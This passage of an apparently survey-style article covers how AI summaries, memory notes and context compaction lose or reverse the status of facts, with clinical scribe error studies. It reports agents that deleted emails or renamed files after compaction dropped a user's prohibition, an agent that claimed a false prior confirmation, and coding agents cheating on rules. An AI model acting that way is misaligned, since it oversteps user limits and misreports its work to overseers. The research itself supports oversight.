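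World knowledge can't be the whole explanation either. The models had the same knowledge when given the first prompt and still answered "Thomas Kyd". But the obsolete statement may have had such a strong effect because it agreed with what they had learned in training. Most facts in a patient's chart or an agent's log are new to the model, so obsolete ones might do less harm there.

More context made the errors more common. In a separate test on the shortest list, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the prompt grew from about 4 statements to about 34, even though the prompt always included the current statement.

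*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 facts that had really changed, such as an athlete's team or a politician's office, with dates from Wikidata, a public database. Without stored statements to read, two models answered only 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions correctly, so prior knowledge affected the results less than in the previous experiment.

Murshed compared two methods of choosing which stored statements to show a model. For each of 468 test questions, both methods put the same statement first, and that statement was current 98.9% of the time. Only one method also included older versions of the same fact.

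| Model | Without older versions | With older versions | With older versions, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

When the statements had no years, the models could not reliably tell which was current, so the drop mostly reflects missing information. Qwen2.5-14B did worse than it would have by guessing between two versions. The current statement came first in the list, and the model may have taken the last one as the latest. Its answers did depend on the order. In a related comparison, reversing the statements turned a 22.9-point loss from another retrieval method into a 13.9-point gain. Murshed left out retractions, in which a later entry marks an earlier one as wrong.

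Dates help a model identify the current statement only if they are correct. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models tasks such as booking a meeting room. A calendar in the prompt showed the correct room, and a stored note named the old one. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored a plain note, but when the note appeared to be newer than the calendar, it followed the note in up to 100% of cases. Averaged over the other conditions, a later date on the note made this model 56 percentage points more likely to use the old room, compared with 26 points for the smallest model. A difference of one day was enough to produce an effect.

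Preferring the later date is usually sensible, and it counted as a mistake in the experiment only because the calendar was authoritative. The same situation can arise in a medical chart when a doctor copies last week's text into today's note, which gives an old finding today's date.

### STALE and implicit updates

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a benchmark of updates that nobody announces. They call such an update an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions:

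- **Incompatibility.** An earlier message supports a belief, and a later message makes that belief invalid. In symbols, m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a), which means that the new message m_n, together with general world knowledge K, implies that the old value v_o of an attribute a no longer holds.
- **No explicit invalidation.** No message after the first one negates the belief, corrects it or marks it as out of date. Phrases such as "I no longer" and "actually, I now" would break this condition.

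The conflicts come in two types. In the same-attribute type, both messages are about the same thing, such as the city where the user lives. For example, a user who once mentioned living in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the knock-on type, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day says months later that they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but a commuting plan based on the bicycle would now be useless.

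Language models generated 400 scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Each pair of messages sits in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, most of it unrelated. Three probes for each scenario make 1,200 questions in all:

- **State resolution** is a direct question, such as "Does the user still commute by cycling?"
- **Premise resistance** is a request that assumes the old state, such as "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"
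- **Implicit policy adaptation** is an ordinary request that mentions neither message, such as "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgments 95.8% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models that read the history directly.

| Type of conflict and probe | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
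|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute: direct question | 92.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Same attribute: false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Same attribute: ordinary request | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 |
| Knock-on: direct question | 69.0 | 42.0 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Knock-on: false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Knock-on: ordinary request | 55.0 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
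| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 55.2%, among models without a separate memory system. It recognised 92% of same-attribute changes when asked directly, but accepted the false premise in 70% of those scenarios. It did worse on knock-on changes in every probe.

At least some of the low premise scores may reflect deference to the person asking. The request comes after the update and describes the user as riding a bike every day, so an assistant might reasonably treat it as the latest information and conclude that the leg has healed. Chao and colleagues count this as a failure. The direct and ordinary requests are better evidence of whether a model has noticed the change.

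STALE cannot measure how often a model discards a fact that still holds, because every scenario in it contains a real change. StateMemBench includes cases where the fact still holds, and nearly all the systems in that study did well on them.

Failure to find the newer message explains only some of the errors. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini. It retrieved the newer evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but even when it did, 56.1% of its answers were wrong. Searching for contradictory wording would also miss most conflicts. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector of opposing words flagged only 18.1% of the sets of memories that contained a conflict.

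Later work on STALE has used newer models but has not tested them in the same way. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 draft an answer from retrieved extracts, then used further model calls to check the draft for outdated assumptions and repair it. The system scored 73.6%, up from 68.6% for an earlier version. This score is for the whole pipeline, so it is not comparable with Gemini's 55.2%.

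Sun and He also measured how well models spot outdated assumptions in a draft by checking its claims. GPT-5.5 caught only 38% of these assumptions in answers to ordinary requests. A weekend plan for Seattle may be based on the outdated assumption that the user lives there without stating it, so a checker that looks for false statements may find none.

### The backup in the invented log

In the invented log, the failed restore check at 11:05 is an implicit update to the 10:02 backup entry. The log records each event as it happens, so the two entries are easy to order. The only hard step is inferring that the company has no working backup.

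In STALE's terms this is a same-attribute conflict, and it is easy to detect because both entries contain the word "backup" and are only an hour apart. The 11:05 entry also affects whether it is safe to delete the old table, although it doesn't mention the table. Deleting it would have been fairly safe at 10:30 but would be reckless at 11:10.

A program that kept only the newest statement about each item would first have to recognise that "backup of the old table" and "backup file" refer to the same item. Murshed found that a program matching subjects by their full names put the current fact first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name. The figure fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

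The newest-wins rule works for the tests, where 48 passes replace three failures. Applying it to the user's 10:44 instruction not to delete the old table would be dangerous. If the agent had added "delete old table" to its plan at 11:10, that would be the newest entry about the table, but an agent's plan does not cancel a user's instruction. The summarizer has to consider who made each statement as well as when.

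How much help a model gets with the backup depends on the request:

| Request | What the wording gives away |
|---|---|
| Does the old table have a usable backup? | Names the item and raises the possibility that it has failed |
| Since the backup is fine, can the agent delete the old table? | Names the item but assumes the outdated state |
| What should happen before anyone deletes the old table? | Leaves out the backup, though a good answer depends on it |
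| Summarize the log. | Nothing |

### What question-answering scores predict about a summary

Question-answering tests can show which kinds of update a model handles badly. If a model misses knock-on changes even when a question points to them, its summaries of records with such changes deserve checking. Test scores don't measure the error rate of those summaries, because each question directs the model to one item, while a summarizer has to work out the status of every item without that help.

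The question may even cause the model to compare the two entries. Chao and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, in two Qwen3.5 models. They found clear links from the question to both the old and the new message, but only weak links from the new message to the old one. This correlation comes from a small sample and does not show how the models reached their answers, but it raises the possibility that a model asked only for a summary would never connect the failed restore check with the completed backup.

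However, a direct question is not always the easier task. GPT-5.4 recognised 9% of STALE's knock-on changes when asked about them, but took 17% into account when giving advice. A summary also doesn't have to deal with a false premise, and it can give both entries with their times so the reader can see what happened.

A good answer is also weak evidence that the notes behind it are good. *DyadMem* (2026) describes a test in which models first stored memories from a long interaction and then answered questions. One model scored 74.9% on the questions although it had stored only 18.6% of the memories it should have, so someone who read its notes instead of the record would have missed most of the important information. About 8% of the answers that received credit had no support in the memories the model retrieved.

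Models seem to favour old values as a history grows longer. *MemTrace* (2026) compares accuracy early and late in a growing history. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 66.0% to 39.7% on questions about current values, but only from 59.6% to 47.1% on questions about past values. Two other models also did better on current values at first and on past values later. Summaries often have to describe how a value changed over time, and questions about this were the hardest, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring 11.0% by the end.

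The scoring method closest to what a summary needs comes from Uddin and colleagues. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates conversations over weeks or months and includes requests for open-ended answers, such as documents and recommendations. For each request, one list of criteria covers the valid information that the answer must include, and another covers the outdated information that it must leave out. The score is

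max(0, P − λ(1 − A)),

where P is the share of required information present, A is the share of outdated information correctly absent, and λ is the proportion of all the criteria that concern outdated information.

In the one-week conversations, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored similarly for including the right information (115.4 and 114.2 out of 300), but the penalty for outdated information lowered their scores to 84.7 and 72.2. The researchers read 25 failed recommendations from the best memory system on that task, and 16 had failed because the system used an outdated preference. Requests to recall information failed mostly through omission. One generated project summary left out the collaborators and the risk assessment, which the user had added after the original plan.

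Even this method weights every criterion equally. Suppose a summary of the invented log correctly reported the tests, the user's instruction and the unsent notification, but also described the backup as fine. With three required facts and one outdated claim to avoid, it would score 75%, even though the backup's current status is what an overseer would most need to know before allowing anyone to delete the old table.

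## What happens when a record is condensed in stages

A model can recognise an entry as obsolete only if it also reads the later entry that overturned it. When a record is too long to read at once, software condenses it in stages, and the two entries may never appear in the same prompt. Each stage also rewrites the text, so a correction or qualifier kept in one stage can be lost in the next.

### Three ways to condense a long record

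One common method is to split the record into chunks, have a model summarize each one, and then have it summarize the summaries. Suppose the software splits the invented log after 10:31. The summary of the first chunk will report a completed backup and three failing tests, because that chunk contains nothing later. The summary of the second chunk might leave out the run in which all 48 tests passed, because a clean run is unremarkable without the earlier failures for context. The final summary would then report three failing tests, even though the model did not misread its input at any step.

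Another method carries a running summary forward. The model reads the record in order and rewrites the summary after each new stretch. An old statement and its correction now appear in the same prompt, as long as the old statement is still in the summary. But repeated rewriting can wear away a qualifier. Over three updates, the result of the access-log scan might change like this:

- "A scan of one server's access log found no evidence that the migration exposed customer emails."
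- "An access-log scan found no exposure of customer emails."
- "No customer emails exposed."

Each version is close to the one before it, and each cut removes words that seem to add little, but the last version contains the same negation error as the faulty summary of the log.

Compaction produces a running summary that an agent has to work from. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Codex, Claude Code and other widely used agents start compaction when the history nears the model's input limit, and each later compaction condenses the previous summary along with whatever the agent has done since. The full history usually stays in storage, but the agent no longer works from it. Going back to it for every request would be slow and expensive. At the prices and speed the paper gives for Claude Fable 5, condensing 800,000 tokens into 100,000 costs $13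 and takes about 26 minutes.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's later behaviour can't reveal a bad summary, because every later step depends on that summary. Suppose a summary made at 10:50 left out the user's instruction not to delete the old table. The agent might then add the deletion to its plan, and the next summary would report that plan accurately.

| Method | What the model reads at each stage | How status gets lost | What could repair it |
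|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks, then summaries | One chunk, and at the end only the summaries | The correction is in a different chunk from the statement it overturns | The correction survives in its own chunk's summary |
| Running summary | The last summary and the new entries | Repeated rewriting removes a qualifier | A later entry repeats the qualifier, or the software rereads the original |
| Compaction | The last summary and the agent's work since then | The summary omits an instruction, and the agent carries on without it | The user repeats the instruction, or the agent searches the stored history |

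### How small losses add up

Even a very reliable summarizer will make errors if it runs often enough. Suppose each pass preserves the status of a claim with probability p, and nothing restores a status once it is lost. After k passes, the claim is still right with probability p^k. For n independent claims,

expected number of wrong claims = n(1 − p^k)

chance of at least one wrong claim = 1 − p^(nk)

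If p, the probability that a claim survives one pass, is 0.99, the claim survives five passes with probability 0.951. Across 40 claims, about two will be wrong, and the chance of at least one error is 87%. The 0.99 is illustrative, not a measured rate.

Claims in real records are not independent. A summary that misses the failed restore check will be wrong about the backup and probably also about whether it is safe to delete the old table. This dependence leaves the expected number of errors unchanged but concentrates them in fewer summaries. In the extreme case, where all 40 claims depend on the same entry, 95% of final summaries would have no errors and the rest would get all 40 claims wrong.

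Some claims are also less likely than others to survive a pass. Suppose 36 of the 40 always survive, while the other four survive each pass with probability 0.9. The average for the first pass is still 0.99, but after five passes each of those four claims has a 41% chance of being wrong. A high average can therefore hide poor results on a few important claims, such as prohibitions.

The loss per pass isn't constant either. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 unusual project constraints, such as a rule to deploy only in EU regions, in a simulated 88-turn conversation and had a model compact it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the constraints survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. If every round had kept 91%, about 75% would have survived all three. The first round shrank the text ninefold, and the next two shrank it by less than half each.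 Perhaps the first round could cut mostly padding, while the later ones had little left to cut except content.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) reported a different pattern in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Their coding agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The loss slowed, because if each summary had dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first did, almost none would have been left by the tenth.

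These averages combine very different models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. The GPT models also compacted often, averaging up to 28 times per run in one setting. They may account for more of the late summaries, which would make the loss within a single run look steeper than it was.

### Two widely applicable-sounding figures

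*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes what agent software should log and cites two results. Compactors kept only 17% of user constraints on average, and when agents turned past conversations into lasting memories, they gave some claims too much authority in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Both figures are accurate, but the original papers show that neither is a general failure rate.

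The 17% comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They study side constraints, which are user instructions that limit how a task is done and continue to apply to later steps, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". Their test suite, ConPACT, inserts 15 such constraints into long histories of chat, tool use and online research. After compaction, an LLM judge checks whether the constraint is still present.

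Retention varied widely around that average. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in one setting and 6.7% in another. When one set of histories was 10,000 tokens long instead of 100,000, the better open models kept about 90%. Retention was worst in the chat histories, which joined about 128 separate conversations on average, so a constraint from the first conversation might reasonably have seemed to no longer apply. Retention was also low for constraints that had not been inserted. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that software users had written in real GitHub issues.

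Shah and Kathrotia suggest that rewriting, not shortening, causes constraints to disappear. They cite a study in which agents solved as many coding problems when software replaced old tool output with placeholders as when a model summarized it. ConPACT's results suggest otherwise. A method that kept only the last five turns, word for word, lost almost every constraint from the first turn. Salle and colleagues also note that both methods in the coding study kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it.

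ConPACT mainly measures whether a summary includes a constraint, not whether it misstates one. Omitting a constraint becomes a status error when the rest of the summary implies that the forbidden action is allowed, for example by listing "delete old table" as the next step.

### Loss without wrong answers

Compaction can lose a lot of information without causing a model to state anything false. Zahn and Chana had Claude condense 2,000 facts about how strongly drugs act on their targets into a summary of about 3,000 characters. When they asked about individual facts, the model answered 40% of the questions correctly and replied to the other 60% that it didn't have the information.

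The true loss was probably greater than 60%. If the summary had kept 40% of the facts, it would have had fewer than four characters for each, so the questions were probably more often about facts it had kept. The test also provides little evidence about status errors, because the facts never changed and a question about a missing measurement makes the gap obvious. An omission is harder to notice when a summary mentions a completed backup but leaves out the failed restore check.

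Lost information led to wrong answers in a test by Tirmazi and colleagues. They gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and explained that the summary would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. The answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such checks, made far fewer errors in the same space, so limited space doesn't fully explain the loss.

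### Why task success can hide a lost prohibition

On realistic benchmarks, compaction often looks harmless. Salle and colleagues had agents replicate machine-learning papers, rebuild programs and train small language models. They compared the default method, in which the agent summarizes its own work, with four variations:

- clearing old tool output as well;
- saving the full history to a file that the agent could search;
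- removing the agent's reasoning before it wrote the summary;
- having a smaller model write the summary.

None of the alternatives did consistently better than the default, and some did much worse. GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the smaller model wrote its summaries. Each setting had only two runs per task, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

The agents could continue after compaction because most of what they needed was on disk. An agent that forgets which parts of a program it has written can read its files and rerun the tests. But a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation. In the invented log, the old table looks the same on disk whether the user has protected it or the agent hasn't deleted it yet.

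A benchmark score may not reveal the loss, because it mostly measures the finished product. An agent that copied the original program's source code would break a rule but could still pass the tests. Salle and colleagues saw cheating, but it began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain why it started.

Salle and colleagues took 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions and used an LLM judge to check whether the next compaction summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81% overall, far more than in ConPACT. They lost 6.2% of the constraints that described what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. These rates cover a single compaction. A judge from another model family put the overall loss at 24.5% rather than 19%.

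The effect on behaviour is clearest in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 sessions. In one example, the summary had changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

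The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent made deletions in 28 of those sessions and none in the other 47. Someone who checked only the mailbox would have concluded that those 47 sessions had gone well, although the agent no longer had the instruction that was supposed to stop it.

### How memories gain authority

Many agents also condense past conversations into short notes for later tasks. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these notes preserve who said something and what the statement permits. For example, an assistant might suggest a flight that the user never accepts. If the note records the flight as the user's decision, it turns a proposal into a commitment, an error the paper calls authority collapse.

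The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations. The user stated a claim directly in one conversation in each pair, while in the other the same claim came from a source that did not authorize the later action, such as a tool or the assistant. Seven models then wrote notes under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems, and an LLM judge classified the results.

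The 48 out of 49 counts every combination that gave a claim too much authority at least once. On average, the notes gave the claim too much authority in 17.8% of the unauthorized cases, kept it with its proper limits in 8.2%, and left it out in the other 74%. The one combination with no such errors left out all 350 claims.

These omissions hid much of the problem. When the notes included a claim from an unauthorized source, they gave it more authority than it had about two-thirds of the time. With one set of instructions, requiring models to keep the claim raised the error rate across all unauthorized cases from 21.6% to 55.8%.

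Once the notes had lost the source, later models could not distinguish the two versions. They took the action in 50.3% of cases where the source didn't authorize it and in 49.4% of cases where the user had authorized it. Errors can also spread when software extracts memories from a compaction summary. Shah and Kathrotia warn that paraphrase errors in the summary then become stored facts.

### When compaction changes status

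Changed content seems to be much less common than missing content. Chen and colleagues studied failures that compaction caused in agents that repaired code or searched the web. About 90% of these failures were omissions, and the rest involved changed or invented information, sometimes combined with an omission.

One of the changed summaries made a finished job look unfinished. An agent had removed calls to a function from one file and was supposed to leave another file alone. In the summary, the task became removing the function everywhere, so the agent did that and broke the code. In a web search with three candidate answers, the summary listed two as awaiting verification and omitted the third, which the agent had already partly verified. The third was the right answer, but the agent never returned to it.

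Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined a single case in which a user asked a coding agent to fix the way text copied from a terminal program. The agent worked out in its reasoning that an extension could intercept the program's copy function, but compaction occurred before it had written any of the extension. It then told the user that this was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki reran the session from just before the compaction. The agent followed its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 runs with the program's default summaries.

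Of those 35 summaries, 26 flatly stated that the approach could not work, which reversed the agent's conclusion. The summarizer could not see that conclusion directly because the software did not show it the agent's reasoning. Some agents then treated the summary's claim as something they had established themselves. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no public way to intercept the copy function.

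The newer GPT-6.1 Terra did worse. All 20 of its summaries presented the unfinished work as a completed investigation, and the agent did not follow the original plan in any of the runs. These rates are weak evidence about compaction in general, because Woolford and Suzuki chose a session in which it had already gone wrong. In the runs with the original model, Qwen3.8-27B, how the summary described the work's status also had no clear link to whether the agent returned to its plan.

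In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured how often summaries misstate permissions. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, worked through artificial tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. A program flagged summaries for two AI readers to check. The readers confirmed a false permission in 1 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B and 14 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b. False restrictions were more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%.

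Many of the false permissions were status errors. Across three sets of test runs, 18 of the 42 cases followed a withdrawn approval, and 21 followed a comment by someone without authority to approve the action. In one case, a person approved a renaming and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still described the renaming as conditionally approved. The agent that continued from this summary carried out the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false statement with neutral text, the agent did not carry out the renaming in any run.

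Across two such sets of runs, replacing false permissions reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, though Chu decided to combine the sets after seeing the results. In a later set, the number fell only from 17 to 11 out of 48.

The low rates probably understate the problem. The readers saw only flagged summaries, and a human who checked a sample found more errors than they did. The rates also cover all the tasks, but only some involved a withdrawn approval, so the risk of reporting a withdrawn approval as valid was higher in those tasks.

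## How often summaries of patient and case records get status wrong

Most counts of these errors come from medicine, and most of those cover notes about a single consultation. Status can change within minutes during a consultation, as when a doctor proposes a test, offers a choice of drugs or decides against a splint. Errors in these notes tend to present plans and passing suggestions as completed acts. When summarizing longer records, models more often present old events as new. Only a few small studies cover longer records, and none measured how often a summary lists a resolved problem as current.

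### Negation errors in consultation notes

An AI scribe is software that drafts a doctor's note from a recording or transcript of a consultation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 scribe notes, nearly all written by GPT-4. Most of the transcripts came from mock primary-care consultations between clinicians and actors playing patients. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing the scribe.

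The doctors found 191 sentences out of 12,999 (1.47%) that the transcript did not support. They classed 82 as fabrications and 56 as negation errors, in which the note negated a clinically relevant fact. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. Negation errors affected 0.43% of sentences, or about one note in eight if no note had more than one. Asgari and colleagues considered them the most concerning type because they mostly appeared in the plan for the patient's care and contradicted what the doctor and patient had said.

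The figure of 56 may be too low. A note that denies a symptom the patient reported clearly fits the definition, but the doctors could have classed the opposite error, a symptom the patient denied but the note recorded as present, as a fabrication. The scheme also had no category for temporal status, so if a note described a planned scan as done, the doctors had to put the error under another heading.

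The average of one error in every eight notes also combines good and bad versions of the software tested during development, so the finished product may have done better. The notes came from 18 experiments with 25 notes each, and one abandoned method produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes for comparison, and the total appears to include those notes.

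### What three commercial scribes got wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three scribes on sale in the summer of 2026. They ran 142 consultations through the products and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 came from the collection of mock consultations that Asgari and colleagues had used, 45 were American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. None of the products had access to a patient record.

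A language model searched every note for errors in twelve separate passes. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each candidate error, and a third model decided the cases on which they disagreed. After this review, 618 findings remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. In separate samples, one doctor upheld 20 of 21 findings and another upheld 12 of 12. The rate depends on how strict the reviewing models are. When given a more lenient instruction, one of them flagged nearly every note in a sample.

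The 31.3% covers all kinds of error, including wrong doses and invented names. Fox and colleagues grouped similar findings into 17 clusters. The table shows eight clusters that mainly concern whether something happened, when it happened or whether the patient denied it.

| Error in the note | Findings | Consultations | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative time, such as "yesterday", turned into an invented date | 44 | 17 | About 20 |
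| History from a remote consultation written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | About 13 |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | Not estimated |
| Vague date of onset, such as "last December", given an invented year | 21 | 2 | Not estimated |
| Advice or questions recorded that the consultation did not contain | 20 | 8 | Not estimated |
| False denial of swelling or redness | 16 | 4 | Not estimated |
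| Alternative options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | Not estimated |
| Retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | About 2 |

The findings column overstates the number of errors, because several of the twelve passes could find the same error and Fox and colleagues did not merge the duplicates. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, the 618 findings reduced to about 265 errors. A simpler method, which grouped findings by similar wording, gave 352 to 529. If duplicates were as common in the planned tests, the 32 findings would represent 14 to 27 errors.

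Counting consultations is safer. Planned tests appeared as completed in notes from 11 of the 142 consultations, or about 8%. Nearly every consultation produced four notes (one product wrote two versions), so the error rate per note was probably lower.

The planned-test and alternative-option clusters both contain planned-as-done errors. In one consultation, the patient still had to arrange an electrocardiogram with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. In another, the doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. A model using a written clinical rubric graded 44 of the 46 findings in these two clusters as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The true number may be higher because the reviewing models upheld this kind of error less often than any other.

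A doctor suggested a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace instead. Notes from two of the products recorded the thumb splint as applied. Failure on such a plain retraction is surprising because recent models do well on question-answering tests with one clearly stated correction. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error, a withdrawn proposal reported as carried out, into any category from earlier studies of scribes. But all 11 findings come from one consultation, so they show only that the error can occur.

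The false denials are the clearest negation errors. One patient reported inflamed knees, and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. An allergy error is harder to classify. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer when asked about allergies, and the note listed an allergy to aspirin. Nobody can tell from the recording whether this was a reversed denial or an invented answer. Either way, the error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

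Some of the other clusters partly reflect how Fox and colleagues ran the test. The products converted "yesterday" into a date by counting back from the day of the test, which would often give the right answer in a real clinic. The reviewing models rated only 2 of the 44 findings about invented dates as highly important. Excluding the findings about invented dates and identities, the two kinds that access to a patient record might have prevented, lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

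### Contradictions in emergency summaries

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize an emergency doctor's note for each of 100 visits to a San Francisco hospital. The median note was about 800 words and the median summary 235. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary for statements that contradicted the note (inaccuracies), statements with no basis in it (hallucinations), and omissions of relevant information.

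Inaccuracies were by far the least common problem, with 10 in the 100 summaries, while hallucinations affected 42 summaries and omissions 47. But nearly all the inaccuracies seem to involve status or negation.

| Inaccuracy | Number | Example | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up details | 3 | The summary advised the patient to get appointments that were already booked | Status: scheduled item given as not yet arranged |
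| Examination findings | 2 | A negative result on a test for dizziness became positive | Negation |
| Interim plan given as final | 2 | The summary gave a handover plan to wait for laboratory results, but the final plan was to discharge the patient | Status: superseded plan given as current |
| Treatment in the department | 1 | A doctor ordered paracetamol, but the patient never received it | Status: planned-as-done |
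| Scan result | 1 | An abnormal scan of the pelvis became normal | Negation |
| Social history | 1 | A former drinker who had never smoked became a former smoker | Neither |

The last column applies the definitions of status and negation errors to the examples from Williams and colleagues. They give only one example per row, so the exact count is uncertain, but at least six of the ten inaccuracies were status or negation errors, and possibly as many as nine. When GPT-4 contradicted a note, it usually named the right test, drug or appointment but got its status wrong.

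An emergency doctor rated the potential harm of each of GPT-4's errors on a scale from 0 to 7. Inaccuracies had the highest average, but it was only 0.70. The older GPT-3.5 summarized the same notes, and 36 of its summaries contained an inaccuracy, compared with ten inaccuracies for GPT-4. This large improvement from one model to the next is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these rates to the models of late 2026.

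### Records that cover more than one visit

When patients return to hospital, a summary has to separate what is happening now from what happened last time. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, tested this with the sentence that usually opens an emergency doctor's note, which gives the patient's relevant history and the reason for the visit. GPT-4o wrote this sentence with access to up to seven documents from the patient's last hospital admission, about 5,600 words on average.

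Golchini and colleagues first used a prompt without examples, and two errors kept recurring. The model presented a chronic condition as an acute complaint, which they call timeline collapse, or assigned an earlier test result to the present visit, which they call result misattribution. They warn that timeline collapse could lead to unnecessary tests and that result misattribution could falsely reassure a doctor.

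For each new patient, Golchini and colleagues then used software to find the three most similar cases with the same kind of complaint, and added the opening sentences doctors had written for those cases to the prompt as examples. Timing errors became much less common but did not disappear. The researchers did not count the errors before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The examples may have helped by showing the model where a doctor's sentence separates history from the present complaint.

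In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) counted the timing errors made by their system, which turns a hospital discharge summary into a timeline. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed every event in the document, gave each one a date or date range or marked it as happening before the admission, and then wrote a new summary in date order. The 52 documents came from patients with a psychiatric diagnosis, though many of these patients were in hospital for another reason.

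Human reviewers, working with two psychiatric clinicians, checked all 15,891 events and found 608 timing errors (3.8%). All but two of the documents had at least one. However, the reviewers checked labels on a timeline, not sentences in a summary.

Many of the labels were too precise. In 175 cases, the model gave a date to something the document only placed before the admission. Of these, 151 concerned drugs the patient was already taking, and 24 concerned basic facts such as sex or age, where a date does no harm. Putting the admission date on an old prescription could make the drug look new, and a doctor looking for the cause of a new symptom might then suspect the wrong drug. An automatic judge missed nearly all of these errors.

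Recording a new condition as an old one can matter as much as the reverse. One patient, who had been paralysed for about thirty years, became depressed during a three-week hospital stay after their breathing got worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that marking the depression as older than the admission would have hidden that it began in hospital.

The model made few negation errors in this test. Apart from timing errors, the reviewers found only 21 errors, 7 of which were hallucinations. So at most 14 of the 15,891 events, fewer than one in a thousand, could have been listed as present when the record said absent, or the reverse. But the model was listing events one at a time and had been told to preserve negated findings exactly. Writing a summary also requires combining and shortening events, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

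The model wrote the 52 final summaries from timelines that the reviewers had already corrected. An LLM judge flagged 262 possible errors in the summaries, and people confirmed 39 of them, spread over 13 summaries. These errors all arose when the model wrote the summaries. A system that ran without human correction would also carry some of the 608 timing errors into its summaries.

The longest records appear in *TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for estimating a patient's risk of cancer. GPT-4.1-mini reads several years of coded diagnoses, test results and prescriptions in sections, updating a running summary and keeping a separate list of important events. A doctor and a doctoral student checked 113 events that the system had identified in the records of 30 patients. They judged 102 to be correct, 6 to be misinterpretations and 5 to have timing errors.

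Typically, the system called an event "new" when an earlier entry had already recorded it. Dropping the earlier entry from a running summary would produce this error, but Zeng and colleagues did not trace the cause. The mistake matters for detecting cancer because a new abnormal result may need more urgent attention than one that has been stable for years.

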